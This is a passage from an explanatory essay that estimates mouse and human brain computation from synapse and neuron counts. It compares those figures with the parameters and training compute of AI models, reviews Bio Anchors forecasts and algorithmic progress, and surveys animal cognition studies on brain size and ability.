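or roughly 10¹². But the mechanistic method mostly counts events at synapses, so it may make more sense to divide by the ratio of synapses, and for that we need to know how many synapses a mouse has.

The best direct measurements come from the MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) project, which reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. Bae and colleagues recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, and photographed almost all of them with five electron microscopes over six months. Software joined the images into a three-dimensional model and found 524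 million synapses.

The team checked the software against 8,611 synapses they had marked by hand. They found that 96% of its detections were real and that it had detected 89% of the synapses present. Correcting the count for both errors, by multiplying by 0.96 and dividing by 0.89, raises the total to about 565 million.

The larger of the reconstruction's two parts had 337 million detected synapses and 84,035 separately identified neurons. With the same correction, this gives

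337 million × 0.96 ÷ 0.89 ÷ 84,035 ≈ 4,300 synapses per neuron.

If the rest of the mouse cortex is similar to the sample, the cortex's 13 million neurons have about 56 billion synapses. That is a big assumption, since the sample came from one region of one animal.

For humans, Carlsmith cites two works by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar that give a figure of 240 trillion synapses, one for the cortex and the other for the whole brain. If the figure is for the cortex, the human–mouse ratio is about 4,300, not far from the 3,600 suggested by brain mass.

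| Basis for scaling | Human–mouse ratio | Mouse FLOP/s, if a human has 10¹⁵ | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,214 | 8.2 × 10¹¹ | 3.1 |
| Synapses, estimated from brain mass | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 3.6 |
| Synapses, estimated from counts in the cortex | 4,300 | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | 3.6 |

Scaling by neurons therefore gives the mouse three to four times as much computation as scaling by synapses. This difference is about half an order of magnitude, much smaller than the four orders of magnitude of uncertainty in the human figure. Much of the uncertainty in the human figure cancels out when we compare the two brains. If each spike at a synapse takes 100 FLOP instead of one, both brains' figures rise a hundredfold and their ratio stays the same. The ratio changes only if human and mouse neurons work differently, for example in how often they fire or how much computation their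 dendrites do.

Energy use gives some reason to scale computation by the number of neurons rather than synapses. By Herculano-Houzel's estimates, a human brain uses about 1,300 times as much energy as a mouse brain, close to the ratio of their neuron counts. If each human neuron has three or four times as many synapses but uses hardly more energy, spikes probably reach each synapse less often, so the extra synapses would add little to the number of events per second. This is only suggestive, because a spike may use a different amount of energy in each species, and signals travel further in a larger brain.

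### What a detailed simulation costs

A 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex shows how much more computing power it can take to imitate the biology in detail. A team led by the Allen Institute in Seattle and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The title of the team's paper gives 9 million neurons, which works out at about 2,900 synapses per neuron, fewer than in the MICrONS sample.

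The model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments, and the computer calculates how electrical signals move between them. The technology news site GeekWire reports that Fugaku, which can perform 4.42 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. During that time the machine could have performed

4.42 × 10¹⁷ × 32 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A machine that used its computing power as efficiently as Fugaku did would therefore need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s to run the simulation in real time. That is more than ten million times the 10¹² FLOP/s estimated above for the entire mouse brain.

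Most of this capacity probably went unused. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes 1.2 million FLOP per simulated second. If each neuron has 300 compartments, and each compartment takes as much computation as a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, nine million neurons would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per simulated second, thousands of times less than Fugaku could have performed. Supercomputers often spend much of their time moving data instead of doing arithmetic, and the neurons in this run were spread over nearly 159,000 computing nodes, with fewer than 60 on each. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the same machine.

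Even 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about 3,000 times the scaled estimate for a mouse, because the Fugaku team wanted to reproduce the electrical activity inside the brain's cells, while Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. With the same computation per neuron as in the Fugaku simulation, simulating the 21 billion neurons that GeekWire gives for the human cortex would take 3 × 10²² FLOP/s. That is more than the 7 × 10²¹ operations per second that a 20-watt brain could perform under Landauer's principle, so it can't be a measure of what the brain itself does.

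The simulation leaves out plasticity (the way connections change with experience) and neuromodulators (chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons), and it has only a crude version of the signals from the senses. The simulation software's website, Neulite, describes the neurons as "perisomatic" models, which put the active electrical machinery in and around the cell body and treat the dendrites as passive. So the run doesn't show whether active dendrites greatly increase the brain's computation.

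### Computation over a lifetime

So far we have compared rates of computation, but a person has much longer to learn than a mouse. To account for this, we can multiply each brain's rate by the number of seconds it has been working. The result is a total number of operations, like the training compute of an AI model.

A human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or nearly 32 years, performs

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

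A mouse lives for about two years, or 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds. At 10¹² FLOP/s its brain performs

10¹² × 6.3 × 10⁷ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Over a lifetime, a human brain does about 16,000 times as much computation as a mouse brain, a gap of 4.2 orders of magnitude. Three of those orders come from the difference in computation per second, and the other 1.2 come from the human's longer life. With the lower mouse estimate of 2.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, based on cortical synapses, the lifetime gap grows to 4.8 orders.

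These totals are a crude measure of learning. They include everything the brain does, such as controlling breathing and keeping the animal upright, and hours of sleep count the same as hours of practice. They also leave out what both species inherit through their genes, and nobody knows how many operations of learning it would take to replace that inheritance.

The choice of ages also matters. If we count only the human's first two years, the total is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and the gap between the child and a mouse of the same age is back to three orders of magnitude. At two, though, a mouse is near the end of its life and a child is just beginning to put words together.

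## Where do AI models fall on the same scale?

Researchers compare an AI model's parameters with a brain's synapses, the operations it performs each second with a brain's FLOP/s, or its training compute with the operations a brain performs over years of learning. A model can have far fewer parameters than a human brain has synapses and still use far more computation in training than the brain does in 30 years.

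### A 2026 model on three scales

AI companies publish few of the numbers that these comparisons need. The best recent figure for training compute comes from Anthropic, whose chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discussed how to track the progress of models like Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan stated that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that this total includes the later stages of training.

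The only estimates of the number of parameters are guesses by outsiders. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of AI hardware, suggests that the Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters, meaning those used for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Nesov assumes that about an eighth of the parameters are active at a time, which implies 3.6 trillion in total.

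The mouse cortex has about 56 billion synapses and the human cortex perhaps 240 trillion. The model has 3.6 trillion parameters, which is 64 times the mouse figure and 1/67 of the human figure, so it lies about halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. If only active parameters count, the model's total is 8 times the mouse figure and less than 1/500 of the human figure.

To compare running speeds, we need the number of operations per token. A model performs about two for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. At 100 tokens per second, the Opus model would perform

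2 × 450 billion × 100 = 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

That is 90 times the rough estimate of 10¹² for a mouse brain, and about an eleventh of the 10¹⁵ for a human brain.

However, a model's FLOP/s depends on how fast it runs. At three tokens per second, about the pace of speech, the same model performs 2.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, not much more than a mouse brain. A data centre that uses that one model to run a thousand conversations at once, each at 100 tokens per second, performs 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 90 times the human figure. We can't tell from a count of operations whether this is one large mind or a thousand small ones.

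A human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has used about a hundred times as much computation.

| Comparison | Mouse | Claude Opus 4 model | Human | Model compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the cortex, or parameters | 5.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.6 × 10¹² (a guess) | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 67 times smaller |
| FLOP/s when running | 10¹² | 9 × 10¹³, at 100 tokens per second | 10¹⁵ | 11 times smaller |
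| FLOP in a lifetime, or in training | 6 × 10¹⁹ | up to 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | up to 100 times larger |

The model can be behind in operations per second and ahead in total operations because it learns from so much text. Nesov assumes about 60 tokens of training text for each active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is

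6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is under the 10²⁶ that Anthropic gave, though Nesov chose the assumptions with that limit in mind. A person reading three tokens per second without a break would need about 285,000 years to get through 27 trillion. The model gets through them in months because thousands of chips work on different parts of the text at the same time.

The result for parameters is the hardest to overturn. Even a model ten times larger, with 36 trillion parameters, would have fewer than the 180 trillion synapses at the bottom of AI Impacts' range for the human brain. The other two results depend on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation. If the brain performs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the model runs nine times faster than the brain. If it performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a human lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP and the model's advantage in training disappears.

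Anthropic's largest models probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, since the statement covers only "most" of the year's releases. Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0, which is about 300 human lifetimes of brain computation.

### Animal brains and small models as units

Counting operations is also a common way to estimate how many artificial minds the world's computers could run. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) tries to forecast the number of AI systems with traits that might make people take their interests seriously, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence. In one of the paper's two methods, Shiller assumes that some share of the world's computing power goes to such systems, then divides that share by the amount one mind needs.

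Shiller considers several values for that last number. The whole human brain gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But much of the brain controls the body and processes signals from the senses, and people born with only one hemisphere can function normally, so Shiller suggests that the parts needed for a mind might take only 10¹³ or 10¹⁴. A mouse brain, again at 10¹², stands for a simpler mind. (A table in the paper lists the mouse at 7 × 10¹³ instead, which looks like a slip.)

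The paper's other units are Meta AI models with published parameter counts, each processing 100 tokens per second. Llama-2 7B has 7 billion parameters and performs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about as much computation as a mouse brain. For Llama-3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the paper prints 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but its formula gives about 8 × 10¹³, roughly a twelfth of what a human brain uses.

Estimates of the number of digital minds depend heavily on how much computation each mind is assumed to need. In Shiller's moderate scenario for 2030, the world's AI chips can perform 6.16 × 10²³ FLOP/s, and 0.01% of that goes to digital minds. This is enough for about 62,000 minds if each needs as much computation as a human brain, or 44 million, about 700 times as many, if each needs as much as Llama-2 7B.

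Shiller thinks AI models are a more sensible guide than brains because future systems are unlikely to copy biology. Even small language models can do things that no non-human animal can. Llama-2 7B, for example, can write a passable letter, though it is nearly equal to a mouse in FLOP/s. But a mouse can find food in an unfamiliar field and raise a litter, so equal computation doesn't mean equal ability, or even the same kind of ability.

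FLOP also vary in precision. A floating-point number can take up 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits of memory, and fewer bits make it less precise. Shiller lists Nvidia's B200 chip at 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1.8 × 10¹⁶ with 4-bit numbers. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per human brain, one chip therefore matches 4 or 5 brains with 16-bit numbers and 18 with 4-bit numbers. Nobody knows how many bits of precision a synapse should count for in this comparison.

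### Forecasts built on the comparison

Matching the brain's computing power has not been enough for a machine to match a person's abilities. Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computation from the retina, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that a supercomputer would match the brain's computing power before 2010 and a personal computer would do so by 2030. If ability depended mainly on computation, these would also be the dates when such machines matched people. The first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ for the brain, did so in 2008, but it had no software that could do what a person does.

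Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, estimates how much computation it would take to train a model as capable as a person, using reference points from biology called anchors. One anchor is the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up, and another is the total performed by the brains of all animals over evolutionary history. For the central anchors, the report starts with a model that uses about as much computation as a human brain when it runs, then estimates how much training it would need.

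The computation needed to train a model depends on what Cotra calls the time horizon, roughly how long the model must act before it can tell whether it did well. A horizon of a day instead of a second requires 86,400 times as much computation, almost five orders of magnitude more. Cotra made separate estimates for horizons of different lengths, up to years, and took a weighted average of all the anchors. To turn this into a date, she forecast the growth of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Her median date was in the 2050s.

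Cotra also compared a game-playing model with a honeybee. Such comparisons help check estimates of how much machine computation is equivalent to a brain's. If a model and an animal that perform similar amounts of computation can also do things of similar difficulty, a model that performs as much computation as a human brain might match people. With as much computation per neuron as a human brain, a honeybee's 810,000 neurons would perform about 9 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. It is hard to judge whether playing the game is more difficult than finding flowers, because neither the model nor the bee can do the other's task. People's rankings will depend on whether they are more impressed by strategy or by flight and navigation.

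Six years later Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reviewed how the forecast had done. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Cotra credit for expecting AI to improve mainly through more computation. But dates in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible to Alexander, who puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The review traces the error to the growth rates, using data from the research group Epoch AI that John Crox had compiled in 2025:

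| Growth per year | Cotra's forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but didn't account for training runs getting longer.

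Differences in yearly growth rates compound quickly. Over six years, growth of 3.6 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 2,200, while growth of 10.7 times a year multiplies it by 1.5 million. The second result is nearly 700 times the first, a gap of 2.8 orders of magnitude.

Cotra said in the report that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown retrained programs that recognise objects in photographs and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012. The best program of 2019 needed 44 times less than AlexNet, and the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving about every 32 months, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on the broad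 abilities that interested her.

That adjustment went in the wrong direction. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that estimates from the same data can vary by about a factor of ten, depending on how hard the target is to reach. An old program can reach an easy target with a bit more computation, so new algorithms seem to save little, but it might need an enormous amount of computation to reach a hard target, or might never reach it. AlexNet's performance was an easy target by 2019, whereas AI companies are always working on tasks that are still hard.

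### Were the anchors sound?

Judging by Alexander's account, the method was good but one input was wrong. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had objected in 2021 that the anchors were unsound, because nobody had shown that the amount of computation in a brain determines how much a machine needs.

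The evolutionary anchor is the easiest to criticize. Nearly all of its computation takes place in nematodes, the group of tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*, because they vastly outnumber other animals. There is no obvious reason why the number of worms in the soil over hundreds of millions of years should affect how much computation it takes to train an AI model. An average of several estimates is more reliable than any one of them only if they are all rough measurements of the same quantity.

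Alexander replies that the strange anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancelled out and the forecast barely changes if we keep only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days. This is a better defense of the forecast than of the anchors. If the extreme estimates are irrelevant, the whole case rests on the human brain, and it was luck that the extremes balanced. Alexander grants that the average may have succeeded by luck.

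An accurate date would be weak evidence for the brain anchor anyway. When effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, it gains an order of magnitude in just under a year, so an error of three orders in the anchor changes the date by only

3 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 2.9 years.

Basing the model's size on the mouse brain instead of the human brain, with everything else unchanged, would make the forecast date about three years earlier. Very few such forecasts are accurate enough for us to distinguish the right anchor from one a thousand times too small.

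Yudkowsky also expected a new approach to AI to overturn the calculation, just as aeroplanes went from impossible to build at any price in 1900 to something many people could build by 1920. Alexander judges that this had not happened by early 2026. Models that reason at length before answering had sped up progress from 2024, but they still relied on large trained networks. On this point, Cotra's assumption of steady, measurable progress has held up better than her critics expected.

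### Better algorithms change the exchange rate

Any exchange rate between brains and machines would soon be out of date, because better algorithms can let later models reach the same ability with less computation, while the brain's figure remains the same. For example, if one model needed 10²⁴ FLOP of training to learn what a person learns by the age of 32, a later model could learn it with less.

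Epoch AI expresses this with the formula

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

If new methods let developers reach a given level of ability with a tenth of the computation, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount the old methods would have needed. Hernandez and Brown used the same idea to estimate that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. A factor of 25 came from better algorithms and a factor of 300,000 from more computation.

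To measure more recent progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave every model a single capability score, chosen so that the scores and the difficulty of each benchmark together predicted the results as well as possible. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

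where k shows how much capability rises with computation and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they looked at three families of Llama models. The models in each family differ in training compute but share the same methods, so the differences in capability come from computation. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying training compute by

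e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year, but this estimate is very uncertain. The estimates from three Llama families are 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a higher best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50.

We can use these rates to convert a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 into the amount that would have had the same effect with the methods of 2020:

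| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gain over six years | Equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra's forecast) | 5 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 times (Alexander's review) | 730 | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 47,000 | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 1 million | 10³² |

A Claude model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has used a hundred times the computation of a 32-year-old brain. With 2020 methods, reaching the same ability might have taken between 70,000 and 100 million such lifetimes of computation. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given ability by 4.7 orders of magnitude in six years, more than the 4.2 that separate a mouse from a human in lifetime computation. We therefore can't infer much about a model's ability from the claim that it is "as large as a human brain" unless we also know what year it was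 trained.

Even knowing the year isn't enough if the value of an improvement depends on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A new design might be 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Epoch AI describes a similar pattern in experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ gives more than 20,000 times, though this is far beyond the scale of the experiments. If improvements do depend on scale in this way, the conversions in the table are too simple, because no single number applies to both small and large runs.

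Much of the gain may also come from better data. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. The usual count of training compute leaves out the computation that went into the larger model. Similarly, a student who learns calculus from a textbook in a few months benefits from the work of earlier mathematicians, which a count of operations in the student's brain leaves out.

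Later training can also raise a model's ability without making it larger. Kaplan explains that developers first train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing practice tasks well. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Anthropic ran these tests under varying conditions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

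## Do animals with more neurons think better?

To test whether brain size predicts ability, researchers can give the same task to species with very different brains and see which measure of the brain best matches the scores. The main candidates are brain mass, brain mass relative to body size, the number of neurons in the whole brain, the number in the cortex or pallium, and neuron density (neurons per milligram of tissue).

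Animals rank differently by brain mass, total neurons, cortical neurons and neuron density. An African elephant has a heavier brain and more total neurons than a person, but far fewer cortical neurons. Mice have a much higher density of cortical neurons than people. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues give up to 122,000 neurons per milligram for the mouse cortex and 21,000 for the grey matter of the human cortex.

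### The encephalization quotient

Large animals tend to have large brains, partly because a bigger body needs more brain to run it. Dividing brain mass by body mass overcorrects for body size. The brain makes up about 2% of body mass in both a 20-gram mouse and a 70-kilogram person, and *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* gives 10% for a shrew.

In the late 1960s Harry Jerison developed the encephalization quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the brain expected for a mammal of its size:

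EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)),

with both masses in grams. With an exponent of 2/3, the expected brain becomes four times heavier when the body becomes eight times heavier. A 70-kilogram person has an expected brain mass of

0.12 × 70,000^(2/3) ≈ 204 grams,

so a brain of 1,509 grams has an EQ of 1,509 ÷ 204 ≈ 7.4. The same calculation for other animals, with typical body masses, gives:

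| Animal | Brain | Body | Expected brain | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.416 g | 20 g | 0.88 g | 0.5 |
| Capuchin monkey | 69 g | 3 kg | 25 g | 2.8 |
| Macaque | 93 g | 7 kg | 44 g | 2.1 |
| Gorilla | 508 g | 120 kg | 292 g | 1.7 |
| Human | 1,509 g | 70 kg | 204 g | 7.4 |

The capuchin and gorilla brain masses come from skull volumes listed by Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*.

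The encephalization quotient (EQ) became popular because it puts humans clearly first, ahead of elephants and whales with much heavier brains. But it is an unreliable guide to cognition in other animals. Capuchins score higher than gorillas, although great apes behave more flexibly and do better on cognitive tests. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* cites this pair as an example of what the quotient fails to explain. The African elephant has an EQ of 1.3, about the same as a squirrel or a camel, which Herculano-Houzel and colleagues consider a poor match for its behaviour.

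The EQ can also change when the brain doesn't. In *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) note that young adult mice of the same sex and age can differ twofold in body mass, and that the larger ones don't have significantly larger brains. Doubling a mouse's body mass lowers its EQ by 37%. According to *Why big brains*, changes in carnivores' brain size have also lagged behind changes in body size over evolutionary time, so a high EQ may only mean that a species has recently become smaller.

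Even the size of the mouse–human gap depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 2/3, the human EQ is about 16 times the mouse's, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. With 3/4, which researchers have also used for some vertebrates, it is only 8 times. Willemet argues in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* (2013) that no single exponent fits all mammals, so there is no "expected" brain size for a mammal of a given body size. When Willemet fitted one line to monkeys, apes and insect-eating mammals together, the largest-brained monkeys and apes fell below it and the smallest-brained insect-eaters fell above it.

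Willemet's other objection applies to any comparison by brain size. Different groups of mammals have brains that are built differently, so a gram of brain in one group is not equivalent to a gram in another. For example, monkeys and apes have about twice as much neocortex (the layered sheet that makes up most of the mammalian cortex) as carnivores whose medulla (the lower brainstem) is the same size.

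In 2007, Deaner and colleagues tested whether EQ and other measures of brain size predicted a general cognitive score for primates, which combined results from laboratory tasks such as telling objects apart and remembering where food was after a delay. Absolute brain size and neocortex size predicted the score, but EQ didn't. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* describes this as the consistent pattern in primate studies. But it's hard to separate the effects of brain mass and neuron number in these studies, because the two rise almost in proportion among primates.

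### Self-control in 36 species

In the best-known broad comparison of animals, MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenter then swaps the tube for a transparent one. The animal must still reach in at the end, though it can now see the food and may be tempted to reach straight for it.

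The other task, called A-not-B, uses three cups. The animal repeatedly finds food under one cup, then watches the experimenter move the food to another. The animal fails if it looks under the first cup.

Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Brain size relative to body size did not significantly predict scores across all the species, though it did among primates. But 23 of the 36 species were primates, and only seven were birds. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reports that MacLean and colleagues found a significant link between brain size and scores in monkeys and apes, but no sign of one in other mammals. On the A-not-B task, only the monkeys and apes did clearly better than chance, but the other groups were so small that this is weak evidence that they can't do it.

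Researchers also disagree about what the tasks measure. In psychology, self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objects to using the term for these tasks, and Kabadayi and colleagues agree that the tasks only require an animal to hold back a movement. They also criticize the A-not-B test because each animal had just one trial, and because looking under the middle cup counted as a failure of self-control even though no animal had formed a habit of looking there.

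### Crows, ravens and parrots

Kabadayi and colleagues repeated the cylinder task with five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws, which are all members of the crow genus. Each bird had ten trials. The table compares their scores with some of those from MacLean and colleagues:

| Species | Brain volume (cubic centimetres) | Correct trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
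| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97% |
| Capuchin monkey | 67 | 96% |
| Coyote | 85 | 95% |
| Gorilla | 490 | 94% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89 | 80% |
| Grey wolf | 127 | 77% |

Jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, though their brains are 94 times smaller. Coyotes did much better than wolves, though wolves' brains are 50% larger. Absolute brain size therefore can't be a general predictor for birds and mammals together. When Kabadayi and colleagues analysed ten bird species separately, both absolute and relative brain size predicted the scores, but absolute size fitted better.

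The task is too easy to reveal differences between the best performers. A raven and a chimpanzee that both get every trial right may still differ greatly in how hard a problem they could solve. The animals also didn't all start with the same experience. Four of MacLean's seven bird species improved during their ten trials, perhaps because they were learning how transparent surfaces work, whereas the crows and ravens had lived with transparent objects since they were young.

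Parrots are another reason for caution. They are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, but their poor results on the cylinder task could reflect either weak motor self-regulation or a flaw in the test (*Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?*).

Neuron density explains part of the crows' success. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that a parrot or songbird brain has on average twice as many neurons as a primate brain of the same size. Crows and ravens are songbirds, and a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams. The scaling rule for primates gives 1.4 billion neurons for a brain of that mass, so a raven might have about 2.7 billion. That is a tenth of the chimpanzee's 28 billion, although the chimpanzee's brain is about 26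 times larger.

Jardim-Messeder, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that crows match primates because they have similarly large numbers of neurons in the pallium. This could explain why crows match monkeys, since a macaque has 1.7 billion cortical neurons, but it can't explain why they match chimpanzees, whose cortex alone has more than twice as many neurons as the estimate for the raven's entire brain. Either the cylinder task requires far fewer neurons than a chimpanzee has, or something besides the number of neurons matters.

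### Carnivores and a puzzle box

Researchers at several North American zoos gave 140 carnivores from 39 species a steel mesh box with food inside, scaled to each animal's body size. Only 49 of the animals (35%) managed to open it. Species with large brains for their body size did better, but absolute brain size alone did not significantly predict success. This is the opposite of the result for primates.

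We can compare these results with the neuron counts of Jardim-Messeder and colleagues, who used the isotropic fractionator on one or two brains from each of eight carnivore species:

| Family | Animals that opened the box | Cortical neurons in a member of the family |
|---|---|---|
| Bears | 9 of 13 (69%) | 251 million (brown bear) |
| Raccoons and relatives | 7 of 13 (54%) | 438 million (raccoon) |
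| Weasels and relatives | 8 of 17 (47%) | 39 million (ferret) |
| Cats | 15 of 52 (29%) | 250 million (domestic cat), 545 million (lion) |
| Hyenas | 2 of 7 (29%) | 495 million (striped hyena) |
| Dogs and relatives | 6 of 25 (24%) | 528 million (domestic dog) |
| Mongooses | 0 of 5 (0%) | 116 million (banded mongoose) |

The number of cortical neurons doesn't predict success here. Bears did best, but the brown bear had only as many cortical neurons as a domestic cat, even though its cortex was nine times heavier. Relative brain size doesn't explain the bears' lead over the dog family either, because the two families had almost the same average.

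This comparison is crude. The zoo animals didn't include domestic dogs, domestic cats or raccoons, and a ferret doesn't represent the larger members of the weasel family well. The bear's neuron count comes from one zoo animal, and Jardim-Messeder and colleagues think its unusually thin cortex may have lost neurons during its life. Animals with strong or nimble paws may also have had an advantage in opening the box. In the zoo study, dexterity didn't significantly predict success, though there was a hint of an effect.

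Jardim-Messeder and colleagues expect dogs to have more complex and flexible cognition than cats, because dogs have about twice as many cortical neurons. They expect raccoons to match dogs despite having brains the size of a cat's. These predictions are testable, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody had yet compared the three animals systematically.

### Telling larger quantities from smaller ones

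In a more graded test, animals choose the larger of two quantities. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* (Bryer, Koopman and colleagues, 2022) combined 49 studies of this ability, covering 672 animals from 33 species of birds and mammals. Some studies used pieces of food and others pictures of dots.

They summarized each species' precision by its Weber fraction, *w*, which is roughly the proportional difference between two quantities that an animal needs to tell them apart. A species with a *w* of 0.2 can distinguish 10 from 12, but one with a *w* of 0.5 needs 10 and 15. The model assumes that an animal perceives a number n with random error, and that the standard deviation of this error is *w* × n. Its chance of choosing the larger of two numbers, m and n, is then

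Φ[(m − n) ÷ (*w* × √(m² + n²))],

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. For 12 against 10 and a *w* of 0.2, the result is 74%. Pure guessing would give 50%.

Species with more densely packed neurons in the cortex or pallium were more precise, and this was one of the strongest relationships in the study. Neuron density in the cerebellum also predicted precision, but the number of neurons there did not. Among primates, a general score from other cognitive tasks predicted precision too. The effects of relative brain size, group size and the amount of fruit in the diet were weaker.

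The result for density depends on the group of animals. The cortical effect came mainly from primates and birds, while the cerebellar one came from other mammals and disappeared when the team analysed primates alone. In most mammals other than primates, density falls as brains grow, so ranking animals by density would favour the smallest brains and put mice above people.

The study was not a fair contest between density and number either. Bryer and colleagues had actual neuron counts for the cortex or pallium of only 12 species. For the other primates they estimated the number from brain mass, using the formula

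cortical neurons = 37.8 million × (brain mass in grams)^0.891.

Neuron counts calculated from brain mass add no information to the mass itself, so they can't show whether neurons predict ability better than mass does. Bryer and colleagues also tested each predictor separately, so their study doesn't show which would still predict ability if the others were held constant.

### Elephants and honeybees

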